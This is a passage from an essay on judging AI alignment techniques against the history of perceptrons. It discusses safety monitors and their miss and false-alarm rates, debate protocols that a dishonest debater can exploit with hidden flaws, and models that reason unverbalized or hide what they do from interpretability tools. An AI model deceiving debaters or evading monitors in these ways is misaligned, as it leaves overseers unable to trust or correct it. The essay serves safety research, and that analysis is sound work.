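The first bound is more like Bell's theorem than von Neumann's, since no better method of communication can get round it. But people can change the goal. Nayebi suggests agreeing on a small set of objectives, such as keeping the system correctable by people, and concentrating on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. So the result counts against a plan to give an AI system every human value at once. Anyone who only wants a system that accepts correction can treat the result more as advice on choosing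 objectives than as an objection.

### Relying on a technique and researching it

In 1969 the main decision about perceptrons was whether to fund more research, and a mistake would either waste money or delay a useful technology. A company judging an alignment technique may also be about to depend on it. If the company trusts a faulty monitor, for example, it may release a model that does serious harm.

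These decisions need different evidence. Whether to rely on a technique depends on the current version. If a debater can hide flaws under the current rules, nobody should use those rules to approve the software for a power station, however promising a later protocol looks. Whether to research the technique depends on how likely a better version is, and the current version's failure is often weak evidence about that. Block defended early perceptrons as a first step, which was a reasonable argument for more research but would not justify relying on a safety monitor already in use.

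A middle course is to use a technique as one check among several. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's monitoring of its products includes tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If a main monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions and a weaker one catches half of those, together they miss only 5%. This works only if the two monitors fail in different circumstances, because a second monitor that misses the same actions as the first adds nothing.

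Success on a test needs the same scrutiny as failure. The linear probe scored 0.999, but on only one kind of harm, one model and two unseen jailbreaks. An attacker who knew about the probe could look for prompts that fool it. Harmful prompts are also rare, so even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts raises about 100 false alarms for every harmful prompt. Smith and colleagues' results are a good reason to develop linear probes as monitors that need little compute, but not to rely on one alone for a model's safety.

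### Where the comparison breaks down

Worst-case limits deserve more weight in safety work than they did in pattern recognition, at least where somebody or something benefits from finding the worst case. Parity was an extreme case that rarely matters in photographs or handwriting, so neural networks could become very useful without an easy way to learn it. But a dishonest debater has every reason to look for the hardest case, such as an argument with a hidden flaw, and use it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments emerged naturally in the earlier experiments with people. This reason for giving limits more weight applies less to Nayebi's first bound, where the hard cases are unfortunate combinations of objectives and beliefs that can arise without anyone choosing them.

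Neural networks also benefited because their tasks stayed the same while computers improved. Handwritten digits were no harder to read in 1989 than in 1969. An alignment technique has to keep working as the systems it supervises become more capable, and progress may make that harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The history of neural networks is therefore no reason to assume that scale will make it easier to supervise models by reading their reasoning. The effect of scale does vary between techniques. Cammarata found his image models about as readable at every size across a 300-fold range.

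It was also fairly easy to see when neural networks had succeeded. By 2012 anyone could count how many photographs a network sorted correctly. Success is harder to recognise when a technique is supposed to reveal what a model is hiding, because a model that hides nothing and one that hides things well can produce the same test results. A failed alignment technique may therefore look successful for a long time. This makes early negative results more valuable than they were for perceptrons, and one impressive demonstration won't always be enough to restore confidence in a discredited technique.

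Seventeen years passed between *Perceptrons* and the chapter that made backpropagation widely known, and 26 more before a network won the photograph contest. An approach that takes that long can't protect anyone from systems that arrive in three years. A safety team with a short deadline can sensibly drop an approach even if it expects the approach to work eventually, and the history of neural networks doesn't show that this would be a mistake.

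But a short deadline has no bearing on whether the approach is sound. If people forget that it was dropped for lack of time, they may come to believe it doesn't work, and researchers who do have time may avoid it. And if every team drops it to meet the same deadline, a full account of how networks operate will not be ready, though it may prove necessary for systems that are better at hiding what they do.

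Defenders of any failing technique can also point to the comeback of neural networks and say that critics have tested only the current version and a better one is coming. Sometimes this is true, as it was for neural networks, but if that answer were always good enough, no result could count against an approach. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging a research programme by its revisions. The programme is healthy if they lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and failing if they only explain away the latest bad result.

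Brown-Cohen and colleagues meet that standard in their work on debate. They named the rule they were changing, proved what the change achieves and stated the conditions it depends on, so a critic can check whether real arguments are stable. Smith and colleagues set a similar standard for SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs would be useful for ambitious tasks later, they should make something new possible today, and that if SAEs failed at a task, it could still be used to measure the progress of later versions. A new SAE would have overcome a known weakness if it matched the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, but not if it only rebuilt the model's activity a little more accurately.
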